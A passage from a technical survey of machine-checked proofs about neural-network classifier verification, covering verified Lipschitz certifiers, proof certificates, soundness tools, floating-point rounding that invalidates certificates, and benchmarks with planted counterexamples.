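The specification of Tobler and colleagues doesn't allow constants such as the −0.7 in this example. They expect adding them to be straightforward, and the constant cancels in Mv − Mu. Until then, a user could supply the constant as the weight −0.7 on a third input that always equals 1. The bound then rises to 2.23 and the certified distance falls to 0.134, because the proof also allows for changes in the third input.

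### The contract and the loop invariant

The central routine, Certify, receives the network's scores, a distance ε and the table of bounds L. In simplified notation, with "ensures" marking the postcondition, it is:

```
method Certify(scores, ε, L) returns (ok)
  ensures  if ok, then for every network N and every input v:
             if N(v) = scores and L contains margin bounds for N,
             then N gives every u with |u − v| ≤ ε the same label as v

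  j := the label with the highest score
  for every other label i:
      if L(j,i)·ε ≥ scores[j] − scores[i] then return false
  return true
```

Certify does not take the network or the input as an argument. Its postcondition holds for every network and input that could have produced these scores, provided that the bounds are correct for that network. Certifying one output therefore takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

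The postcondition restricts only the answer "true" and doesn't mention the correct label, so only experiments can show how useful the certifier is.

A second routine computes each bound by working backwards from the last layer. The list s contains a number at least as large as the norm of each layer.

```
r := |row j of Mn − row i of Mn|, rounded up
k := n
while k > 1
    invariant: r is a margin bound for layers k to n
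    k := k − 1
    r := s[k]·r
```

Dafny needs three lemmas to accept the invariant:

- The Euclidean length of a row is at least the operator norm of a matrix consisting of that row.
- The operator norm of the difference between rows j and i is a margin bound for a network with one layer.
- If r is a margin bound for the later layers and s is at least the norm of the layer before them, then s·r is a margin bound for all of these layers together.

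The first two make the invariant true when the loop starts, and the third keeps it true after each pass. For the two-input network, r starts at √2, which bounds how fast A − B changes with h1 and h2. One pass multiplies r by √2, giving a bound of 2 on how fast A − B changes with the inputs. The loop ends at k = 1, where the invariant covers the whole network.

A program can't calculate every square root or operator norm exactly. The specification therefore defines them only by their properties, in "ghost" functions that Dafny uses in proofs and leaves out of the running program. The program computes upper bounds instead, and each routine's postcondition requires the result to be at least the true value.

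### Approaching the norm from above

The usual way to estimate the operator norm of a matrix M is power iteration. It starts from some vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, and takes |Mv|/|v| as the estimate. The repetition turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. M stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified distance too large, which makes the certification unsound.

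Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and undoes the squaring by taking one square root for each step. The Frobenius norm is never below the operator norm, so the result is always an upper bound. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the bound also becomes tight.

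The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose norm is exactly 3, illustrates the difference. In this example, power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

A certifier that used 2.236 instead of 3 would overstate the certified distance by about a third. Power iteration started from (0, 1) would return 1 however long it ran, because that vector never turns towards the direction with the larger stretch.

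In the two-input network, Gram iteration bounds the norm of the first layer by 2 at the start, 1.68 after one step and 1.4145 after eleven. The certified distance rises from 0.106 to just under 0.15.

Repeated squaring soon produces enormous numbers, so the program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step, truncates the entries to 16 decimal places, and adds an upper bound on the truncation error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so every guess after the first is an upper bound. For √2, starting from 2, the next three guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. All calculations use exact fractions.

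Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny three facts as axioms, without proof: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rule that the norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M, and the rule that the Frobenius norm is never less than the operator norm. These are textbook theorems, so the main risk is an error in how they are written in Dafny.

### Flaws in an earlier certifier, and the results

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the unverified certifier published by Leino and colleagues, all of which let it certify outputs that aren't robust. For a network prepared to expose one of them, the certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance changed the network's label for 8,682 of the certified test images. Two of the flaws are programming errors and the third comes from rounding, so a proof on paper about real numbers would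 not have revealed them.

The flaws don't appear to have distorted ordinary results much. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks using the method of Leino and colleagues, then ran both certifiers on 10,000 test images per network. The figures in brackets are the number of percentage points by which the verified certifier fell below the unverified one.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
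|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLUs | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Distance ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified robust | 95.74% (0.02) | 83.65% (0.05) | 46.12% (0.30) |
| Verified robust accuracy | 95.40% (0.01) | 79.54% (0.03) | 35.95% (0.22) |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

On MNIST the certified share is also close to the true share of robust outputs. Attacks show that the true share is at most 97.46%, which is 1.72 points above the certified figure. But the distances are small. A Euclidean distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.01 each.

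The restriction to plain layers of weighted sums and ReLUs lowers the result on CIFAR-10. According to Tobler and colleagues, the best networks of other designs reach 78.1% at the same distance with unverified certifiers, more than twice the figure here. The computation takes a long time because the images are larger, and exact fractions make each step slower.

The certifier's arithmetic is exact, but its specification treats the network as a function on real numbers, so rounding when the network runs can break the guarantee. The next section gives counterexamples.

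### Certificates that a small program can check

The certifier is short because it relies on one simple inequality. Marabou, by contrast, is a large program with many optimisations. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) consider it close to infeasible to prove such a tool correct directly, so they check its individual answers instead. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When Marabou reports that no counterexample exists, it can produce a certificate, a tree of cases with a list of coefficients at each leaf.

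The coefficients show that a set of inequalities has no solution. In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, take the case where both ReLUs are active:

```
2·x2 − 0.7 ≥ 0      needed for a counterexample
0.3 − x2 ≥ 0        from the precondition
```

Adding the first inequality to twice the second cancels x2 and leaves −0.1 ≥ 0, which is false. The coefficients 1 and 2 therefore prove that no value of x2 satisfies both. A checker only has to multiply and add, however long the solver needed to find the coefficients. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem of linear programming, guarantees that suitable coefficients exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Only equations can be multiplied by negative coefficients.

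A complete certificate for the example needs only one split. Every bracket below would be nonnegative at a counterexample, because a counterexample has h1 ≥ h2, a ReLU's output is never below its argument, and the inputs lie in the box.

```
h1 inactive, so h1 = 0:
   (h1 − h2) + (h2 − x1 + x2) + (x1 − 0.5) + (0.3 − x2)  =  −0.2

h1 active, so h1 = x1 + x2 − 0.7:
   (h1 − h2) + (h2 − x1 + x2) + 2·(0.3 − x2)             =  −0.1
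```

Both sums are negative, so neither case contains a counterexample. The state of h2 never matters.

Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for such trees in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. At each split, the checker confirms that the ReLU belongs to the original problem and computes the bounds for the two branches. At each leaf, it confirms that the coefficients produce a negative constant. It accepts the certificate if every check passes.

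A proof in Imandra shows that whenever the checker accepts a tree, the original problem has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At the splits, it is enough to show that every solution falls into one of the two branches. The leaves follow from the easy half of the Farkas lemma, that a negative sum rules out a solution. The harder half, that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution, is not needed because the checker does not accept a tree with a missing certificate.

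Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 certificates for two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. The checker accepted all of them, as did Marabou's own unverified checker. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve each problem, and the verified checker took about 25 seconds to check each certificate. It is unusual for checking a proof to take longer than finding it, and the unverified checker needed at most 0.03 seconds on average. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the verified checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic and plain lists, which suit proofs better than calculation.

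These certificates still cover problems far smaller than the largest in VNN-COMP. Desmartin and colleagues left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more and switched off some of the bound tightening that Marabou needs for larger networks, since they hadn't yet proved those steps sound. Marabou also can't yet produce certificates for smooth units such as the sigmoid. The soundness theorem applies only to the equations and bounds that the checker receives, so the checker would miss a mistake in translating the network or the property into them.

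### Soundness for every network

A certificate covers one property of one network. For tools that compute bounds without a search, a single proof can show that the method is sound for all networks. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for describing such methods. Its description of DeepPoly, a widely used method based on straight-line bounds, takes 13 lines, whereas the existing implementation has thousands.

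The central obligation for an undecided ReLU is that its upper line is never too low. If the argument z ranges from l to u, this means:

```
for all l, u, z:   if l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u,
                   then max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.75·z + 0.075, the line used for h1 in an earlier section. The general proof has two cases. If z is negative, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. Otherwise, multiplying by u − l reduces the claim to l·(z − u) ≥ 0, which is true because neither factor is positive. If a programmer forgot the constant and wrote 0.75·z, the line would give 0.225 at z = 0.3, below the true output of 0.3, and a solver would return these numbers as a counterexample.

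Verification is difficult because a method's rules can refer to units anywhere in a network of any shape. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, solve this problem with a tool, ProveSound. For each rule, it builds a "symbolic" network that contains only the unit being bounded, the units it reads, and any further units that appear in their bounds. All values are unknowns, and ProveSound assumes nothing about the remaining connections. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether bounds that are correct before the step are still correct afterwards. Singh and colleagues prove that success on the symbolic network implies success on every concrete network it represents.

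DeepPoly also tightens bounds in a loop, replacing each unit in a formula with that unit's own bound, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. The number of passes depends on the network's depth, so the user has to supply an invariant, for example that the formula never exceeds the unit's true value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and still holds after one replacement. If the invariant is true but too weak, the proof can fail even though the method is sound.

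The network can have any number of layers, but the user has to limit the number of units that one step reads. The proof also covers only the short description in ConstraintFlow, not the libraries that people run. Those libraries are large programs in general-purpose languages, and Singh and colleagues consider Dafny and similar tools unsuitable for verifying them.

### Splitting the input box without gaps or endless loops

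A verifier that divides the input box into smaller boxes can report a false proof if it skips part of the input box, even if its answer for each smaller box is correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny to verify the division step in VeRAPAk, a framework that passes the smaller boxes to interchangeable verifiers and attack programs.

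The engine divides the ranges of M inputs into d equal parts each. With M = 2 and d = 4, it splits a box with sides of 10 and 8 into 16 boxes that measure 2.5 by 2. The postcondition requires exactly d^M boxes, all inside the original, with no overlap except at their edges and with volumes that add up to the original volume. These conditions rule out gaps if the original box has positive volume.

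Davis and colleagues also proved that the main loop stops. A verifier might answer "unknown" for a box on the decision boundary however often the engine cuts it, and a range of real numbers can be halved forever, so their model limits the number of cuts for each box. They derive the limit from the smallest gap between two 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2^−149. Halving a range of width 1 reaches that gap after 149 cuts, so 784 inputs allow at most 784 × 149 = 116,816 cuts in succession. Because each cut doubles the number of boxes, a run that is certain to stop could still exceed any practical time limit.

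The proof treats the verifiers and attack programs as black boxes that may return any permitted answer, including "unknown" every time. The whole framework is still sound only if each plugged-in verifier is sound.

The model has about 100 lines of program logic and 300 lines of annotations and lemmas, and Dafny checks it in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. However, VeRAPAk itself is a Python program, so Davis and colleagues turned the preconditions and postconditions into tests and ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes. They found no violations, allowing small tolerances for rounding. These tests are good evidence that the code matches the model, but not proof. Tobler and colleagues avoided the problem by running the same Dafny program they had verified.

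### Classifiers inside proof assistants

The proofs discussed so far are about the tools that certify classifiers. If the classifier itself is defined inside a proof assistant, any property of it can be stated as an ordinary theorem. Brucker and Stell took this approach in Isabelle in 2023, with tools that import a trained network and support proofs of its safety or correctness. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover, from 2026, takes it in Rocq for properties that compare several runs of a network.

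*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader system of the same name, built in the proof assistant Lean. A trained network often exists in several versions, such as a Python program, an exported file and a verifier's internal copy, and a proof about one version may not apply to another. TorchLean uses one definition of the network for running, training and verification. The dimensions of each array are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. George and colleagues also proved that the procedure for calculating derivatives during training is exact, provided that the rule for each operation is correct.

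To certify robustness, an external program can propose bounds, which a checker in Lean recalculates before accepting the result. George and colleagues tried this on a classifier with a single layer of weighted sums, which reads 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust to changes of 0.02 per input.

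A more demanding test used 30 instances from an MNIST benchmark in the style of VNN-COMP. Interval bounds in Lean proved none of them, and linear bounds proved 6. An external program proved 13, but those results don't count as checked until Lean has recalculated the bounds. Even the 6 proofs in Lean depend on its built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's core can't reason about. TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is very slow. In one controller experiment, a training step took 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

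A generalisation bound limits a classifier's error rate on new data, so it refers to the true labels of new inputs, which none of these robustness theorems do. Bagnall and Stewart formalised such bounds in Coq, the proof assistant now known as Rocq, in *Certifying the True Error* (2019). *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) does the same in Lean, with a bound based on how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels.

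The simplest bound of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n test examples drawn independently from the same source as future inputs:

```
Pr( true error > test error + t )  ≤  e^(−2·n·t²)
```

For n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0003. So if a classifier gets 3% of 10,000 test images wrong, we can be very confident that its true error rate is below 5%, regardless of the network's size.

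The bound is much weaker if it uses the error on the training examples, because training fits the classifier to them. A simple version multiplies the right-hand side by the number of classifiers that training could have produced. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible settings, so even 60,000 training examples leave a gap of about 30 percentage points between the training error and the guaranteed limit.

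Machine-checking removes errors in the mathematics of such a bound, but a proof assistant can't check that future inputs come from the same source as the examples.

The table compares the size of the problems and the assumptions behind each proof.

| Work | What the machine checked | Size handled | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues, Dafny | certified outputs are robust | up to 1,664 hidden ReLUs | three axioms; exact arithmetic in the network |
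| Desmartin and colleagues, Imandra | accepted certificates rule out counterexamples | up to 137 ReLUs | translation of the network and property |
| Singh and colleagues, ProveSound | bounding methods are sound | any depth, limited units per step | the libraries that implement the methods |
| Davis and colleagues, Dafny | splitting leaves no gaps and stops | any number of inputs | a sorting routine; match with the Python code |
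| Brucker and Stell, Isabelle | properties of an imported network | one network at a time | the import |
| Bagnall and Stewart, Coq | limits on the true error | depends on the number of examples | examples represent future inputs |
| George and colleagues, Lean | slopes, bounds and certificates | 64 inputs and one layer; 6 of 30 MNIST instances | built-in floating point; graphics-processor code |

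The last column leaves out the proof tools, which are also part of the trusted base. For Dafny, these include its translation into formulas and the SMT solver Z3, whereas Lean relies on a small kernel.

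## Tests of whether proofs hold for the network that runs

In 1969 Hoare wrote that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer denied this in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and nobody can know for certain how a physical process will behave without observing it. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

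Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, signed a furious reply to Fetzer, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a "straw man" because, they said, nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had. He denied having called verification useless and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

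The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that Fetzer's opponents sometimes confused a machine with a mathematical model of it. A theorem about a program is a theorem about the model. As in any other applied mathematics, it applies to the machine as far as the model fits, and the evidence that the model fits usually comes from experience. Smith had made a similar point about the model of the world in a specification.

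Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument therefore works only against someone who wants to replace testing with proof. Programmers normally assume that the hardware and the compiler work, and they can list such assumptions and deal with each one, by proof or by other means. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, the kernel's speed, and whether the interface they specified is the one they intended. George and colleagues list such assumptions for classifiers in TorchLean, which separates theorems about exact real numbers from the fast arithmetic that runs the network and states what each mode assumes.

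Most proofs about classifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. This is false for almost every deployed network, and researchers have tested how much it matters.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. The machine rounds every result to fit. In 64-bit arithmetic this gives:

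```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53  =  0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1  =  1
```

The exact answer is 1 in both lines. But 2^53 + 1 needs 54 binary digits, so in the first line the machine rounds it to 2^53, losing the 1. A unit with a 784-pixel image as input adds 784 products, and its result can depend on the order in which the software adds them.

Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why this order is hard to know. Processors that add numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order. The software that runs a network may choose among several algorithms for the same layer, or merge two layers to save time. The ONNX file that a verifier reads records none of this. They also cite a study in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%. That figure includes differences that build up during training, so it overstates the effect of rounding on a network with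 fixed weights.

Rounding can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where rounding error can change the label. They found counterexamples to properties that two verifiers had reported as proved.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a function on real numbers. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as it runs in a given environment. If results vary from run to run, what it proves must be true of every result the environment might produce.

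Many verifiers round their own bounds outwards, but this protects soundness only for a theoretical network that computes in exact arithmetic. Doing the verification in exact fractions doesn't help either, because the deployed network still rounds.

Their propositions concern the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. Interval arithmetic always produces a range that contains the exact sum. The range also contains the sum the machine computes if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision. But if the machine may add in any order, there are always numbers, and an order for the verifier to add them in, for which the range misses a sum the machine could compute.

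In the sum above, for example, interval arithmetic that follows the second line gives the range from 1 to 1, since no step needs rounding. A machine that follows the first line gets 0, which is outside that range. An analysis that follows the first line gives the range from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

Choosing a safe order in advance is difficult. Szász and colleagues prove that neither adding the largest numbers first nor adding those with the largest absolute values first always gives the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard. Methods based on straight-line bounds have the same weakness, because for fixed numbers they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it. The propositions show that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on any ordinary network.

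Szász and colleagues then designed classifiers for handwritten digits to behave differently depending on how they are run. One labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy switched between the same two figures depending on whether it received ten images at a time or one, even on the same graphics processor with the same software.

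Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four such networks and 100 images. All ten configurations detected the hidden behaviour in one network and missed it in two others. They attribute some of the successes to luck, for example when a verifier happened to compute wider ranges than necessary.

One of the two networks that misled every verifier didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. The experiment refutes any claim that these verifiers are sound in practice, but it doesn't measure the risk for ordinary networks, because all the networks tested were malicious.

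### False certificates from a verified certifier

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary networks. The tests targeted the Dafny certifier that Murray wrote with Tobler and Syeda. The certifier's theorem assumes that the network doesn't round. This assumption might have been harmless, because a Lipschitz bound usually overstates how fast the margin can shrink, and the excess could have covered the rounding.

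Murray looked for false certificates. A certificate is false if the certifier certified an input at ε but the running network gives a different label to another input at most ε away. The first search allowed any inputs and any ε. It started from a test image, moved to the decision boundary, and narrowed in on two points on opposite sides of it. Murray stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and confirmed each one in exact arithmetic. The two points were between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6 apart. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances were about 10,000 times larger, up to 0.009.

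These pairs disprove the claim that the certifier is sound for rounded arithmetic, but nobody needs a guarantee at a distance of a millionth. The second search therefore used the standard distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. For every certified test image, it looked for another ordinary image with 256 brightness levels that the network labels differently. It found none on the three ordinary networks. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and to produce a false certificate they would have to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the test and the excess in the Lipschitz bound.

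The certifier never checks that rounding errors are tiny. Murray showed this by letting an adversary set the weights. The altered MNIST network had almost the same accuracy as the original (98.33% instead of 98.40%) and the same Lipschitz bounds, but its rounding errors were about a million times larger. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance, and the search for counterexamples refuted 24 of these certificates. For the altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. More certificates may be false, since the search can miss counterexamples.

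### Adding rounding to the certificate

Rounding can change the output by a fixed step no matter how close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant, however large, can limit the change in output in proportion to the change in input. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a second bound on how much the rounded network's output can differ from the exact network's.

This second bound has to hold for every input within ε of x, and the method computes it layer by layer. It tracks r, a limit on the length of the exact vector that enters the layer, and D, a limit on its distance from the rounded vector. At the start, r = |x| + ε and D = 0. For a layer with weights M and constants b, leaving out a minute term for numbers close to zero, the updates are:

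```
D := (‖M‖ + k·‖M⁺‖)·D + k·‖M⁺‖·r + u·|b|
r := ‖M‖·r + |b|
```

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2^−24 in the 32-bit format, and M⁺ is M with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For a layer with n inputs, k is roughly (n + 1)·u while n·u is far below 1, and grows faster once n·u is larger. The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the others add the error this layer introduces.

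The error formula fails if a number grows too large for the format, because the machine then replaces it with infinity. Before using the formula for a layer, the method checks that no product or sum in that layer can overflow for any input within ε. This check uses the value of D from the previous layer, so the method alternates between checking for overflow and calculating D.

The last layer turns D and r into a limit on the rounding error of the margin. Murray calculates this limit once for x itself, E(x), and once for all inputs within ε, E(ball). With L as the Lipschitz bound, the proof has three steps for any x' within ε of x:

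```
rounded margin at x'  ≥  exact margin at x' − E(ball)
                      ≥  exact margin at x − L·ε − E(ball)
                      ≥  rounded margin at x − E(x) − L·ε − E(ball)
```

If the last line is positive, the running network gives x' the same label as x. The old test required only that the margin exceed L·ε.

In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.3 and L is 2, so the old test certifies any ε below 0.15. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two rounding terms add up to about 0.0000017, which lowers that limit by less than 0.000001. In 16-bit arithmetic, they add up to about 0.014, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.143.

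Larger networks do worse because k grows with the number of inputs to a layer. In 16-bit arithmetic, with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is 1.5 and k is about 3.5, so the bound on the error is larger than the numbers themselves. Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic it certifies everything that the old test does.

### The cost in certified accuracy

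The next table shows verified robust accuracy for six networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a set of 500,000 test records from particle physics, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | With the rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
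| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The loss of certificates is below four percentage points everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses less than one point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The two do differ in the ratio between the length of the input vector and ε, which is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. Rounding errors grow with the input, while the Lipschitz part of the test grows with ε. Murray's search found no false certificates for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at this distance, so many of the lost certificates may be true statements that the new bound is too loose to prove.

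The last column uses measurements that a developer can make before deployment. The developer runs the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and compares the results just before the last layer. The 32-bit error at x can't exceed this difference plus the proved limit on the 64-bit error, which is tiny. The same run gives the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network, which allows smaller values of r. On CIFAR-10, using these measurements recovers more than half of the loss.

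Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also runs the Gram iteration for the layer norms in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error. For CIFAR-10, this iteration takes about 20 seconds, compared with many hours using exact fractions.

### Comparison with ERAN

Murray knows of only one other public verifier that accounts for the network's rounding at this scale, ERAN from ETH Zurich. Its 32-bit mode proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks, largely because that mode also runs the analysis itself in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray therefore modified ERAN to run its analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and allow for the network's 32-bit rounding only in multiplications. This undercounts the rounding, which favours ERAN.

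| Data | ERAN, ignoring rounding | ERAN, with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% |

ERAN does better than Murray's method on CIFAR-10 when rounding is ignored, but falls far behind once it is included. ERAN adds a rounding allowance for each multiplication, and these allowances compound from layer to layer, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single total from the margin. ERAN also had the easier task, since it had to prove robustness only in a box inside the region used for Murray's method.

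However, the choice of networks favours Murray. Murray and Tobler and colleagues trained all of them with the method of Leino and colleagues, which keeps Lipschitz bounds small. The comparison doesn't show which tool would do better on networks trained in other ways.

### What Rocq checked and what remains unverified

Murray proved the theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, using an existing library of results about rounding errors. The proof adds ten axioms, all standard facts about operator norms.

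Murray developed the main ideas in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and used them to write the Rocq proofs, the certifier and parts of the search for counterexamples, and to draft the paper. This matters little for the theorems, because Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. A person still has to check that the definitions, axioms and theorem statements mean what they should, and Murray audited those.

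Rocq didn't check the certifier that produced the figures above, which is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on the three image networks. The evidence for its rounding part is an audit and a test in which the program rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Part of that test is weak evidence, because the program certifies nothing at the standard distances on the networks with altered weights, so it would reject true certificates there too.

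The theorem also assumes arithmetic that preserves 32-bit numbers very close to zero, but TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, replaces them with zero. Murray therefore ran the networks with other software and worked out the necessary correction on paper. The bound on a sum holds for any order of addition, which addresses one of the problems Szász and colleagues raised, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. The theory doesn't cover merged layers, special-purpose hardware, or units such as the sigmoid, whose own calculation involves rounding.

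### Encoding the rounded arithmetic itself

A verifier could instead encode the rounded operations in the formula it gives a solver. Murray describes one tool, FMIPVerify, that does this with mixed-integer programming. It encloses rounded results in intervals of real numbers, so it is sound for the running network but not exact. An exact encoding would have to represent the jumps in every rounding step, and even a small image network performs hundreds of thousands of these steps. FMIPVerify's developers tested it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

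Other researchers translate the network into a C program and check it with ordinary software verifiers, which can handle floating-point numbers. The largest network in one such benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the benchmark's instances.

Mixed-integer solvers usually also round their own calculations. Szász and colleagues also tested an older network that other researchers had designed to cause numerical errors inside verifiers. Three tools gave wrong results on it, all of them based on optimisation, including the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. Encoding the network's rounding correctly would not protect against errors in the solver.

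### Planted counterexamples

Like rounding, programming errors in a verifier can produce false proofs. These errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark with known answers. They chose random points within ε of some inputs and trained small networks to mislabel these points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked each network much harder and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In two of the networks, they measured how close the counterexamples lie to a correctly labelled input. The average distance was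 less than 0.001, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

A verifier that reports one of these 206 instances as proved is wrong, and three well-known tools did so. On two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image by their means, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all ten instances in one of its modes. The cause was a library used by both tools, which treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since corrected it. Tools that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 instances on three other networks, two of them transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver, but nobody has found the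 exact cause.

VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues disclosed that every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so entrants knew in advance that "proved" was always the wrong answer. The original benchmark avoids this problem by including an equal number of inputs without planted counterexamples. The 2026 version added a residual network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

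One false proof refutes the claim that a tool is sound, but the absence of false proofs is much harder to interpret. The verifier PyRAT reported no false proofs on the 186 planted instances it could read, but it also found none of the counterexamples. It gave no answer within the 100-second limit. Murray's failed search on ordinary networks is also hard to interpret, because it tried only five starting points for each image and 200 steps from each. Even much larger searches, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, had missed the hidden counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues.

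## Case studies: proofs about whole systems and use in aviation

Since nobody can specify perception directly, Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole system. A requirement such as "the car never leaves the road" is easy to write for a model of a car, and it can then determine what the network inside the car must do.

### From a system goal to a network property

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe a system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Let Φ be the requirement on the whole system and ψ a property of the network alone. The proof then has two parts:

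```
ψ(N)
for every function f:  ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))
```

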